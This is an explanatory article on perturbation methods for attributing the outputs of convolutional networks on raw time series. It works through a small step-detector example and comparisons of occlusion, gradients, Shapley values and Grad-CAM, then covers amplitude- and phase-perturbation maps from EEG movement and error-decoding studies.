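# Perturbation methods for finding what convolutional networks use in raw time series

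## What a perturbation measures in a network that reads raw signals

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, such as the voltage across the chest in an electrocardiogram (ECG), the voltage on the scalp in an electroencephalogram (EEG), or the air pressure at a microphone. People used to classify such signals by first computing features, such as the heart rate or the power in a frequency band, and then training a classifier on those features. A convolutional network can instead take the raw time series, meaning the samples themselves in one or more channels. Training determines which patterns in the samples affect the output, but nobody knows afterwards which patterns those are.

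In a perturbation method, an investigator changes part of the signal, runs the network again and uses the change in its output to measure how much the network relied on that part. The result is an attribution, a score for each part of the input based on its contribution to one output of the network.

### From samples to a class score

A one-dimensional convolutional network consists of layers of filters. A filter is a short row of weights, say eight. The network multiplies each of eight consecutive samples by the corresponding weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and stores the sum. It then moves the filter along by one sample and repeats the calculation. The sum is large where the signal resembles the shape of the filter. Most networks then set negative sums to zero, an operation called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). The output of a layer is itself a time series with one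 channel per filter (Ismail Fawaz, Lucas and colleagues, 2019, *InceptionTime*), so the next layer can slide its own filters over it, and responses in later layers depend on combinations of earlier ones.

Each response depends only on a limited stretch of the signal, its receptive field. For filters that move one sample at a time, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues give its length as 1 + Σ(kᵢ − 1), where kᵢ is the filter length in layer i. *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and Oates, 2016) proposes a baseline for the field, a network whose three layers have filters of 8, 5 and 3 samples. Its receptive field is 14 samples, or 56 milliseconds at 250 samples a second. The network in *ConvTimeNet* (Kashiparekh, Narwariya and colleagues, 2019), built for transfer between tasks, mixes filters of 4 to 64 samples in each of its four layers, so its longest receptive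 field is 253 samples.

Both networks then average each channel of the last layer over time (global average pooling), which leaves one number per filter. Weighted sums of these numbers give a score for each class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. So although a single filter response depends on a short stretch of the recording, the class score depends on all of it. The averaging also discards the time at which a pattern occurred, so an investigator who wants to know which moment mattered has to find it by other means.

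Training, rather than a person, sets the filters. It adjusts all the weights together, by computing how the error would change with each of them, until the predictions fit the labels. Wang and colleagues only z-normalised their signals beforehand, which means shifting and rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The filters of the first layer can be plotted and compared with the signal because they apply directly to it. Kashiparekh and colleagues found recognisable shapes among them, such as a sharp rise or a rise followed by a fall, along with filters that looked like noise until they disregarded the weights close to zero. Plotting stops working after the first layer, because each later layer of ConvTimeNet runs 165 filters across 165 channels, and its roughly 675,000 weights multiply other filters' responses instead of voltages.

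Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021) observe in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data* that people understand a photograph at once but have no practice in reading a signal as a curve, so judging an explanation by eye may work less well for time series than for images. Anyone can tell whether a heat map over a photograph lies on the dog, but it takes an expert to judge one over an EEG. Even the expert can only report whether the highlighted part looks sensible, not whether the attribution is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes.

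### Occlusion

The best-known perturbation comes from image recognition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position to test whether it located the object or relied on the surroundings. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball" if the ball remained in view. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the top convolutional layer responded to the text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong response inside a network is therefore poor evidence that the output depends on it, which is a good reason to measure the output directly.

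In symbols, let x be the signal, f(x) the output of interest and S a set of samples. The occlusion score of S is

f(x) − f(x with S replaced).

A positive score means the output fell when the part was removed, so the part had been supporting that output. A negative score means the output rose. A mask, an array of ones and zeros, can mark which samples to keep and which to replace, and values in between blend the original with its replacement. Investigators can compute the same score after removing a whole channel or weakening one frequency.

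Kashiparekh and colleagues adapted the grey-square method to time series. They slid a window one tenth as long as the series along it and set every sample inside the window to zero. (They subtracted in the opposite order, occluded minus original, so an important region appears as a dip in their plot.) They illustrated the method with Two Patterns, a simulated data set whose four classes are the possible sequences of an "up" and a "down" movement. On a test series of the class "up-down", the probability of that class fell sharply as soon as the window covered either movement, and the two most relevant first-layer filters responded most strongly at the same places. They rightly call this analysis preliminary, since it covers one series from a data set they picked because a person can see the answer.

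They measured a probability, while many other attributions use the score before the softmax, and a perturbation can change the two by very different amounts. Imagine a network with two classes in which each of ten abnormal heartbeats adds 1 to the lead of the class "abnormal" in that score. Covering one beat cuts the lead from 10 to 9, but the probability only falls from 0.99995 to 0.99988. When a prediction is confident, occlusion scores in units of probability can therefore be close to zero even for beats the network uses.

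### A detector small enough to check by hand

With a real network nobody knows the right attribution, so it helps to have one whose whole calculation fits on a line. Take the signal

(2, 2, 2, 5, 2, 2, 6, 2)

and a network with a single filter, (−1, +1), followed by a maximum over time. The filter computes the difference between each sample and the one before it, and the output f is the largest upward step. There are two bumps on a background of 2. The first rises by 3 and the second by 4, so f = 4.

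Replacing sample 4 with the background value leaves f at 4, because the second bump still supplies the step of 4. Replacing sample 7 instead leaves only the first bump, and f falls from 4 to 3. Replacing both lowers f to 0. Occluding one sample at a time therefore accounts for only 1 unit of the output of 4 and gives the first bump a score of zero, even though that bump alone is enough to keep the output at 3.

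This is redundancy, and whether occlusion can detect it depends on the window size. A window of up to three samples never covers both bumps. A window of four covers both in only one position, samples 4 to 7, where the drop rises to 4 but is also attributed to samples 5 and 6, which are background. No window size is correct. For images, *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows the same photograph with grey patches of several sizes, and the map centres on the main subject only when the patches are large.

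The opposite error occurs when the output depends on several parts together. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the product f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1) as its running example. Setting either input to zero takes the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion credits each input with 1, and the total of 2 is twice the output. Two Patterns is probably closer to this case. The class "up-down" requires both movements, so covering either one removes the evidence for the class, and a small sliding window finds both. A long ECG with the same abnormality in every beat is closer to the step detector, so a small window may find little.

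### The rival methods

Gradient saliency scores each sample by the derivative ∂f/∂xₜ of the output with respect to that sample, or by its absolute value, so it measures the effect of a very small change. In the step detector, f = x₇ − x₆ as long as the second bump is higher, so the gradient is +1 at sample 7, −1 at sample 6 and 0 everywhere else. It is 0 at sample 4 because raising that sample slightly has no effect, although raising it by 2 would change the output. Sarpong and Commey call the general problem saturation, where a feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero because f is locally flat.

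Gradient times input, designed to give sharper maps, multiplies that derivative by the sample's value, xₜ · ∂f/∂xₜ. In the example, it gives −2 at sample 6 and +6 at sample 7. These values add up to f, but in general that holds only for linear functions.

Integrated gradients replaces the single derivative by an average. The investigator picks a reference input b, moves in a straight line from b to x, and averages the gradient on the way:

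(xₜ − bₜ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xₜ dα.

The scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, give zeros or the mean of the inputs as the usual reference. With zeros, every point on the line is the same signal at reduced amplitude, and *TIMING* (2025) objects that the relation between each sample and its neighbours therefore never changes. The same happens with the step detector, where the second bump is higher at every amplitude above zero, so integrated gradients from zero again gives −2 and +6. From a reference of all 2s, it gives 4 to sample 7 and 0 to every other sample. Neither version removes one bump while keeping the other, so neither gives the first bump any credit.

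DeepLIFT runs the network on both the input and the reference, and compares each unit's activation in the two runs. It then works backwards from the output, as ordinary backpropagation does, but at each nonlinearity it replaces the slope with the difference in output divided by the difference in input. The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), as with integrated gradients. Ancona and colleagues found that the scores usually approximate integrated gradients well, but that the approximation can fail in recurrent networks that multiply units' activations together.

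Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output score as a quantity of "relevance" and distributes it backward layer by layer. Each unit's relevance is divided among the units below in proportion to their contributions (weight times activation), and the total stays the same apart from small corrections. A common variant adds a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by values near zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that this variant equals gradient times input if ReLUs are the only nonlinearities, and equals DeepLIFT with a zero reference if the network has no biases and its nonlinearities map zero to zero. The step detector meets these conditions, provided that the backward pass sends everything through the maximum to the winning step, so LRP and DeepLIFT also return −2 and +6. The four methods are derived differently but are the same calculation on this network, so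 their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the signal. It extends the class activation map, which Wang and colleagues applied to time series. At each time t, the class activation map sums the responses Sₖ(t) of all filters k, each multiplied by the weight wₖ that connects that filter to the class. This works only for networks that end in global average pooling and one weighted sum. Grad-CAM also works for other convolutional networks because it replaces wₖ with the gradient of the class score with respect to channel k, averaged over time. It then sets negative totals to zero. The map has the time resolution of the last layer, and the investigator stretches it to the length of the signal. In the example, the one channel contains the seven steps (0, 0, 3, −3, 0, 4, −4). The gradient is 1 at the largest step and 0 at the other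 six, so its average is 1/7, and the map shows 3/7 at the first bump and 4/7 at the second. Both bumps receive scores because of the averaging, which would give a score to any upward step, however small, so the map doesn't show that Grad-CAM recognizes redundancy. Sarpong and Commey list a variant, HiResCAM, that leaves out the averaging to avoid this kind of error.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. To compute them, the investigator starts from a signal with every part replaced, restores the parts one at a time, records how much each restoration changes the output, and averages each part's changes over all orders. If the first bump is restored before the second, it adds 3 and the second adds 1. If the second is restored before the first, it adds 4 and the first adds nothing. The averages are 1.5 for the first bump and 2.5 for the second, which sum to the full 4. This is the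 only method so far that counts the effect the first bump has by itself. Ordinary occlusion gives just one term of this average, the change when a part is restored last, which is 0 for the first bump and 1 for the second.

Computing exact Shapley values for d parts requires running the network on every subset of them, or 2ᵈ runs, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible beyond about 20 parts. Researchers therefore estimate the values from random orderings of the parts. The estimate is unbiased, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orderings. For signals, it also helps to group samples into segments, because a recording of 5,000 samples has far too many parts if each sample is its own part.

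The methods differ widely in how much computation they need. In *Visualizing the processing in the input*, Fleuret counts one forward pass for each position of the occluding mask, whereas a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass regardless of signal length. The table lists the computation alongside the scores from the example.

| Method | Passes for one recording | Sample 4 | Sample 6 | Sample 7 |
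|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one sample, background value | 1 forward, plus 1 per position | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion, one sample, zero | the same | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Gradient saliency (signed) | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 | −2 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | typically 20 to 300 of each | 0 | −2 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from background | typically 20 to 300 of each | 0 | 0 | 4 |
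| DeepLIFT, zero reference | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0 | −2 | 6 |
| LRP (ε variant) | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 | −2 | 6 |
| Grad-CAM (at the step up to the sample) | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3/7 | 0 | 4/7 |
| Shapley values of the two bumps, background value | 4 forward for two parts; about d per sampled order | 1.5 | not scored | 2.5 |

For a 5,000-sample recording, a 500-sample window has 4,501 positions if it moves one sample at a time and 91 if it moves 50 at a time. Going through 20 segments in 100 random orders takes about 2,000 forward passes. Ancona and colleagues mention perturbation methods that needed hours for a single image, but one-dimensional networks are often small and the passes can run in parallel, so computing time will rarely rule out perturbation for signals. Perturbation also doesn't require access to the gradients.

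Occlusion and the gradient methods are more closely related than the table suggests. Ancona and colleagues show that the occlusion score from setting one sample to zero equals the sample's value times the average derivative as that sample alone changes from zero to its actual value. For sample 7, the derivative is 0 until the sample reaches 5, because the first bump determines the output until then, and 1 from 5 to 6. The average is 1/6, and multiplying it by the sample's value of 6 gives the occlusion score of 1. Gradient times input uses only the derivative at the actual value, which is 1, so its score is 6.

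Attribution methods can be expected to disagree on real networks, given how far apart these numbers are for one transparent function. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods use the same reference, path and manner of removal. The two rows for integrated gradients support this argument, because their values differ for the same detector when only the reference changes.

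### What to put in the gap

A convolutional network needs a value at every time step, so removing part of a signal means replacing it, and the replacement has effects of its own. Replacing both bumps with zeros gives the signal (2, 2, 2, 0, 2, 2, 0, 2). The bumps are gone, but each zero creates an upward step of 2 as the signal returns to the background, so f falls only from 4 to 2. This drop of 2 combines the effect of losing the bumps with the effect of adding two dips. The Shapley values also fall, from 1.5 and 2.5 to 0.5 and 1.5.

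Zero is sometimes a less arbitrary replacement than this suggests. Kashiparekh and colleagues worked with z-normalised series, where zero is the mean. In the example, the bumps raise the mean to 2.875, and replacing both bumps with that value lowers f by 3.125. This is closer to 4 than the result with zero, but it still falls short because the mean differs from the background.

Zeroing one sample at a time gives stranger results. Setting background sample 6 to zero turns the step of 4 into a step of 6, so f rises and the occlusion score is −2. Zeroing sample 3 instead gives a score of −1, and zeroing sample 7 gives +1. The largest absolute score in the map is therefore on flat background.

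The −2 is correct in the sense that the detector does subtract sample 6. But if this were a trained network, and every training signal had bumps on a flat background of 2 and no dips, training would not have constrained its response to a dip, so its output there could be anything. A signal with a dip would be an out-of-distribution input. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls this a critical flaw of perturbation methods, since masking the salient parts tends to produce series unlike any real one, and the classifier's outputs for those are unreliable. A large occlusion score could therefore arise because the network lost something it was using or because it received an input unlike its training data, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

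Researchers have tried several ways around this problem. For images, *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) reports the use of random pixel values in place of a uniform patch, to lower the risk that the patch itself acts as a feature. The counterpart for signals is noise, and *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) tests attributions by replacing samples with zeros and with Gaussian noise. But noise contains steps of its own, which makes it a worse replacement than a constant value when the network detects steps. Other methods try to keep the altered signal realistic. According to *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), FIT and WinIT draw the missing values from a trained generator conditioned on the remaining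 values, and Dynamask substitutes a blurred version of the series.

Realistic replacements can cause the opposite problem, making scores too low. Neighbouring samples of a smooth signal predict each other so well that a good generator restores a short gap almost exactly. The output then hardly changes, and the score is near zero even where the network depends heavily on those samples. The replaced window has to be long enough that the generator can't predict its contents from the surrounding samples. With Shapley values, realistic replacements can also give credit to inputs the network doesn't use. For example, if two EEG channels record nearly the same activity and the network uses only one, restoring the unused channel lets the generator guess the used one, which changes the output.

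Sarpong and Commey recount a disagreement over whether to use plain replacement or fill in values from the remaining features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum prefer plain replacement for almost all purposes, arguing that filling in confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland reply that plain replacement evaluates the model at inputs that never occur in real data, and can give implausibly large scores to correlated features. Plain replacement seems better for finding out what the network computes, as long as the replacement does not itself resemble a feature. That is hard to guarantee because nobody knows the features in advance. Repeating the occlusion with two or three different replacement values is an easy precaution, and a score that changes sign between them should be treated as weak evidence.

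### An effect on the output

Occlusion is an experiment, and its result is causal in a narrow sense. The investigator holds the weights fixed, changes only the input, and measures the drop in output. If the network had received the altered input instead, its output would have been lower by that amount. Anyone with the network can check this claim without statistics or a theory of where the signal came from.

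However, it covers only the step from the signal to the output. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions in general become causal statements only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that authors rarely state these assumptions and data meet them even more rarely. Suppose the eight samples come from a heart, and one disease produces both bumps. Erasing sample 7 lowers f by 1 but does not change the heart. Curing the disease would remove both bumps and lower f by 4, which occluding any single sample cannot do. Or suppose the second bump comes from a loose electrode in a hospital that happens to treat the sickest patients. Occlusion would still correctly assign it a score of 1, because the network uses it. The first bump might be the clearest sign of the disease in the recording, even though its score is zero.

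## Movement decoding from EEG: changing the strength of each frequency

Hiding a stretch of the signal works well when the evidence for a class appears at one moment, as it does in Two Patterns. But when a person taps their fingers for four seconds, rhythms over the motor cortex grow weaker or stronger for as long as the movement lasts, so hiding half a second of the EEG removes little that the rest of the trial doesn't also contain. In *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for brain mapping and decoding*, Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) instead kept the whole recording and changed the strength of each rhythm to find out what their movement-decoding networks had learned.

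### The task and the network

The larger data set, the High-Gamma Dataset, comes from 20 healthy people who each completed about 1,000 four-second trials. The direction of an arrow on a screen determined whether they tapped the fingers of their left or right hand, clenched the toes of both feet, or rested. The smaller data set, from a public competition, has nine people, 22 electrodes and 288 training trials per person. Its participants only imagined moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. Each person got a separate network.

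The network has five convolutional layers. The first slides filters of 10 samples, or 40 milliseconds, along each electrode's signal, and the second forms weighted sums across all the electrodes. These two layers have no nonlinearity between them, so they amount to one linear step. Three ordinary convolutional layers follow, with pooling steps that keep only the largest of three neighbouring responses, and a final layer produces the four class scores. The network takes in about two seconds of signal at a time. For each trial, it makes 625 predictions from overlapping windows and averages them to choose the class.

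The baseline was filter bank common spatial patterns (FBCSP), a standard method for this kind of decoding. It splits the signal into frequency bands, finds weighted sums of electrode signals whose power in each band differs most between the classes, and passes the logarithm of that power to a linear classifier. On the High-Gamma Dataset, with frequencies from 0 to 125 Hz, FBCSP reached 91.2% accuracy, and the deep network scored 1.3 percentage points higher. On the competition data, FBCSP reached 68.0%, and the network scored 2.9 points higher. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own, but the network's 1.9-point advantage across both data sets combined is significant.

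FBCSP can only use band power, whereas the network could have used anything in the signal, including eye movements that happen to accompany the hand movements. Their equal accuracy doesn't show whether the network used band power or something else. Schirrmeister and colleagues also trained networks on data without the frequencies below 4 Hz, where eye movements have most of their power, and accuracy on the High-Gamma Dataset only dropped from 92.5% to 91.4%. Networks can therefore learn to decode the movements almost as well without the slow frequencies, but the original networks may still have used them.

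### A correlation map and its weakness

Earlier research had shown that when a hand moves, the alpha rhythm (7–13 Hz) weakens over the motor area on the opposite side of the head, and activity in the high gamma range (here 71–91 Hz) strengthens. The beta band (13–31 Hz) also changes with movement.

Schirrmeister and colleagues first computed correlation maps. For every unit in the network, they measured the power of each frequency band within the unit's receptive field and correlated it with the unit's output over the training data. They then subtracted the corresponding correlations for an untrained network. With each deeper layer, the maps looked more like the correlation between band power and the movement classes.

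This result would be expected whether or not the network used band power. Suppose a unit responds only to eye movements and its output has a correlation of 0.8 with the class "left hand", while alpha power at some electrode has a correlation of −0.5 with the same class. If the two are unrelated within each class, the unit's output and alpha power have a correlation of 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4, even though alpha power has no effect on the unit. Subtracting the untrained network's correlations doesn't remove this correlation, because an untrained unit has little relation to the class. Schirrmeister and colleagues also found that the correlation between unit outputs and class labels rose almost linearly with depth, so the maps of the deeper layers would have come to resemble the class map more or less regardless of which feature the network used.

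### Adding noise to the amplitudes

They acknowledged this limitation and developed a perturbation method to get around it, which they call an input-perturbation network-prediction correlation map.

1. Apply a Fourier transform to every training trial. This rewrites the signal at each electrode as a sum of sine waves, one per frequency, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position in the cycle).
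2. Add a random number to every amplitude, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Keep the phases.
3. Apply the inverse Fourier transform to get an altered time series.
4. Run the network on the original and the altered trial, and take the difference between their class scores before the softmax.
5. Repeat with 400 draws of the noise.
6. For each electrode, frequency and class, correlate the added noise with the change in the class score.

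A positive correlation means that a stronger rhythm at that electrode raises the score for that class. The correlation is evidence of an effect because the investigator chose the noise at random, so the noise can't be related to eye movements or anything else in the trial.

Occlusion changes one part of the input per run, while this method changes all the amplitudes at once and separates their effects afterwards. If the network responds roughly linearly to small changes, the class score changes by Σ gᵢεᵢ, where εᵢ is the noise added to amplitude i and gᵢ is the network's sensitivity to that amplitude. The noise values are independent of each other, so the correlation between the change in score and εᵢ is

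gᵢ / √(Σ gⱼ²).

The squared correlations therefore add up to at most 1, and each of them can be tiny. A window of 522 samples from 128 electrodes has 262 frequencies per electrode, or 33,536 amplitudes. A network equally sensitive to all of them would give correlations of about 0.0055. With 880 training trials and one draw of noise per trial, chance alone produces correlations of around 0.034. After 400 repetitions this falls to about 0.0017, which is why so many are worthwhile. Averaging over neighbouring frequencies also helps. Braindecode's *Amplitude Perturbation Visualization*, a tutorial for a software library that includes this network, uses only 12 repetitions, but it uses training data from 50 people and averages over the alpha band.

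The formula also makes each correlation relative to everything else the network responds to, so the same value in two people's maps may not mean the same sensitivity. Within one map, a value twice as large as another still means twice the sensitivity.

Altered trials could be out-of-distribution inputs, so Schirrmeister and colleagues measured the network's accuracy on them. For all perturbations and all people, it stayed above 99.5% of the accuracy on the original trials. A network that classified all 880 original training trials correctly could therefore make at most four errors on the altered ones. This is good evidence that the noise didn't make the network behave arbitrarily, but it also shows that the perturbation was small. No rhythm was removed completely, so the map shows how sensitive the score is to slightly more or less of a rhythm, not how much accuracy the network would lose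 without it. If either of two rhythms were enough for a confident decision, small changes to one might have no effect, for the same reason that a small change to the lower bump left the step detector's output unchanged.

The type of noise matters too. EEG amplitudes are generally much larger at low frequencies, so adding the same noise everywhere is a small relative change to alpha and a large one to gamma. Hartmann, Schirrmeister and Ball (2017), in *Hierarchical internal representation of spectral features in deep convolutional networks*, therefore multiplied each amplitude by a random factor close to 1. Additive noise is like using the gradient to measure importance, while multiplicative noise is like using gradient times input. Suppose the amplitude is 20 for alpha and 1 for gamma, and that one extra unit of amplitude changes the score by 0.1 for alpha and by 1 for gamma. Gamma then appears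 ten times as important as alpha with additive noise, but half as important with multiplicative noise. Both results are correct, so a claim that one band matters more than another needs to specify the type of noise.

### Peaks in three bands

Averaged over all classes and electrodes, the absolute correlations had clear peaks in the alpha, beta and gamma bands. Schirrmeister and colleagues found similar peaks in the accuracy of common spatial patterns when it had to tell two classes apart from a single frequency band. This comparison is useful because it shows that a simpler method, without a neural network, could also tell the classes apart using the bands to which the networks were sensitive.

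The directions of the effects also made sense. More alpha and beta raised the score for rest, and more gamma lowered it. In the scalp maps for the gamma band, the score for a hand movement rose with the amplitude on the opposite side of the head, as expected from the anatomy, and the maps also distinguished hand movements from foot movements. Schirrmeister and colleagues report that no earlier visualization of decoding from scalp EEG had shown this for high gamma. The score for the right hand fell with more alpha over the left motor area. It also rose with more alpha over the right motor area, which is harder to interpret.

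These results make it unlikely that the networks relied on eye movements alone. Changing the amplitudes while keeping the phases moved the scores in the expected direction at the expected places. It is still unclear how much of the 92.5% accuracy depends on band power. The networks used for the maps also differed slightly from those in the accuracy table. For the accuracies, Schirrmeister and colleagues used 44 electrodes over the motor cortex, because including the others made decoding worse. For the maps, they used all the electrodes to cover the whole scalp, and left out a standardization step.

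### The gradient of the same quantities

The chapter *Perturbation Visualization* in Schirrmeister's thesis describes a faster version of the method that Klaus-Robert Müller suggested. The inverse Fourier transform is differentiable, so a program can reconstruct the signal from its amplitudes and phases, run the network on it, and propagate the gradient of a class score back to the amplitudes. This is gradient saliency for the strength of each frequency rather than for each sample, and it avoids the hundreds of forward passes per trial.

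The gradient and the perturbation should agree if the network is close to linear around the trial. For Gaussian noise the relation is exact. The slope of the best-fitting line between the noise and the change in output equals the gradient averaged over all the perturbed inputs. So the two versions differ when the gradient at the original trial is untypical of its surroundings. Take an output that depends on a single amplitude A as

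f(A) = A + sin(10A).

The function A + sin(10A) rises at an average rate of about 1 over any range of several units. But its derivative, 1 + 10cos(10A), ranges from −9 to 11, so the gradient at one point can easily have the wrong sign. Adding noise with a variance of 1 to A averages out these oscillations and gives an estimated slope of almost exactly 1. For the movement networks, the gradient and the noise-based estimate probably differ little, because the noise was too weak to change many decisions. However, accuracy is a coarse measure of how close the function is to linear.

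Both versions can miss a response that isn't monotonic. If the score is highest at a medium amplitude and drops on either side, the gradient at that peak is zero, and so is the correlation if the noise is symmetric. Effects can also cancel in the average when a band raises the score in half of the trials and lowers it in the other half.

### Phase, layer by layer

A network that uses band power can't compute it with a linear filter alone, because the filter's response to a rhythm rises and falls with the phase. It also needs a nonlinearity and some pooling over time to measure strength independently of phase. Hartmann and colleagues investigated where in the network this happens, using EEG from 14 people in the same data set. Their networks used all 128 electrodes and had a mean test accuracy of 88.6%.

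They applied the amplitude noise as before but measured its effect on the filters inside the network instead of on the class scores. They also added a phase perturbation. For each frequency they drew a random shift from a normal distribution N(0, π), and applied the same shift at every electrode so that the electrodes stayed synchronized with each other. A phase shift moves a filter's peaks in time without necessarily changing its average, so the average response is no use here. Hartmann and colleagues instead correlated each filter's responses before and after the shift. In an illustration in *Perturbation Visualization*, this correlation is 0.97 for a phase-insensitive filter and −0.94 for a phase-sensitive one. They then related the phase shifts to this similarity, frequency by frequency. (They presumably used the size of the shifts, since forward and backward shifts reduce the similarity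 equally.)

Sensitivity to phase was highest in the earliest layer and fell with depth, while sensitivity to amplitude rose. Hartmann and colleagues numbered the layers from the one that combines the electrodes, and each band had its own turning point:

| Band | Layer in which phase sensitivity vanished and amplitude sensitivity levelled off | Length of one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| High gamma (50–100 Hz) | 2 | about 13 ms at 75 Hz |
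| Beta (13–30 Hz) | 3 | 50 ms at 20 Hz |
| Alpha (7–13 Hz) | 4 | 100 ms at 10 Hz |

High gamma lost its phase sensitivity in layer 2 in every person. In four people, alpha lost it as early as layer 3, along with beta. Cycle length may explain this order. The first pooling step takes the maximum of three neighbouring responses, spanning about 12 milliseconds, which is nearly a full cycle of high gamma but only a small part of an alpha cycle. The phase of a slow rhythm therefore stops mattering only after repeated pooling. Hartmann and colleagues make a related comparison with wavelet analysis, which also uses short windows for fast rhythms and long ones for slow rhythms, but they leave it as a question for further work.

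Hartmann and colleagues also looked at the stretches of EEG that activated each filter most. In the first layer, many of these resembled sine waves. Those in the alpha and beta bands came in two opposite phases, half a cycle apart, whereas the sines and cosines of a Fourier transform are a quarter of a cycle apart. Opposite phases would suit a network whose nonlinearity suppresses negative responses, because one filter then captures the upper half of the wave and its opposite captures the lower half. In the last layer, some preferred patterns were more complicated, such as oscillations that grew towards the end of the window. The paper calls this first evidence, which seems right because it comes from inspecting plots rather than from a perturbation.

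The phase results also call for caution, because shifts this large almost completely scramble the phases, while the amplitude noise changed amplitudes only slightly. The sizes of the two sensitivities therefore can't be compared, only their trends over the layers. Accuracy on altered trials was checked for amplitude noise, but not for scrambled phases.

### Errors, and voltage instead of frequency

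The method doesn't depend on the Fourier transform. An investigator can add noise directly to the voltages and correlate the noise at each electrode and moment with the change in the class score. This would show very little for the movement networks, because the phase of an ongoing rhythm differs from trial to trial. A higher voltage at a given moment strengthens the rhythm in some trials and weakens it in others, so the effects cancel. This version works when the brain's response has the same shape and timing in every trial, as after a sudden event.

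Völker, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Transfer Learning for Error Decoding from Non-Invasive EEG*, used the same architecture to detect whether a person had just made or noticed an error. In one experiment, 31 people reacted quickly to the middle letter of five and sometimes pressed the wrong button. In the other, four people steered a robot through a menu with a brain–computer interface, and the errors were wrong steps. The voltage maps for both experiments had their largest correlations 300 to 500 milliseconds after the error, when a more positive voltage at central and fronto-central electrodes raised the score for "error". This coincides with a known component of the brain's response to errors. Among other differences, the menu experiment showed an early effect at the back of the head. In that experiment, people could only recognize the error by seeing it.

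Völker and colleagues also tested the networks trained on one experiment with the data of the other. With 64 electrodes, networks trained on the buttons experiment were 48% accurate on the menu experiment, and those trained on the menu experiment were 42% accurate on the buttons experiment, where guessing gives 50%. Völker and colleagues suggest that this may be because the frequency maps differed strongly between the experiments. The result is also a reason to be careful with the voltage maps, because two networks can share the most prominent feature of their maps and still do no better than guessing on each other's task.

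Other maps from the same laboratory have no clear interpretation. In *The signature of robot action success in EEG signals* (Behncke, Schirrmeister and colleagues, 2017), people watched videos of robots succeeding or failing at pouring a liquid or lifting a ball. A linear classifier of voltages had done better on this task than common spatial patterns, so Behncke and colleagues concentrated on voltage maps. They describe the frequency maps as "rather noisy-looking" and don't show them. For pouring, the network was right 78% of the time in its best interval, and the voltage map had two peaks at the back of the head, about 3.1 and 3.7 seconds into the video. To find out what the viewers' brains were responding to, they measured how much the successful and failed videos differed at each moment, and how much each video changed from frame to frame. Neither measure had an obvious relation to the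 peaks.

For lifting the ball, the pattern was spread across the scalp and began abruptly at about 4.75 seconds, around when success or failure first became visible. The timing is more informative than the location. Behncke and colleagues suggest that the mirror neuron system may be involved, but call this speculation. The map describes a network that was only 60% to 65% accurate on this task.

Behncke, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2018), in *The role of robot design in decoding error-related information from EEG signals*, used a network to identify which of two robots a person was watching, with 78% accuracy. The network's voltage map peaked at about 3.2 and 5.0 seconds, at the front and back of the head. The visual difference between the robots was nearly constant throughout the video, so its size can't explain why the map peaked at those times. In all these maps, the voltage perturbation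 showed where and when the network was sensitive, but not what in the video had caused the voltage.

### An electrode that matters without carrying the signal

In the map for the right hand, the score oddly rose with more alpha over the right motor area. The obvious explanation is that alpha increases there when the right hand moves. An argument that Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) made in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* provides another explanation.

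Take two electrodes, C3 over the left motor area and C4 over the right. The alpha amplitude at C3 consists of a part s that depends on the movement and a part n that is noise. The same noise reaches C4, which receives nothing else:

C3 = s + n, C4 = n.

Let s be 5 when the left hand moves and 3 when the right hand moves, since moving the right hand weakens alpha on the left side of the head. A real left-hand movement would also weaken alpha at C4, but the example leaves this out. The noise is 1 or 4, whichever hand moves. The best possible classifier subtracts C4 from C3 and outputs "left" if the result is above 4.

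| Movement | s | n | C3 | C4 | Output C3 − C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left hand | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Left hand | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Right hand | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Right hand | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

C4 alone is useless for distinguishing the hands because it has the same values for both. But raising C4 by 1.5 in the first trial lowers the output from 5 to 3.5 and changes the answer to "right". In the perturbation map, C3 has a correlation of +0.71 with the output and C4 has −0.71, so the two electrodes look equally important. If only half of the noise reached C4, the best classifier would compute C3 − 2 × C4, and C4, which carries no signal, would have the stronger correlation, −0.89 against +0.45 for C3.

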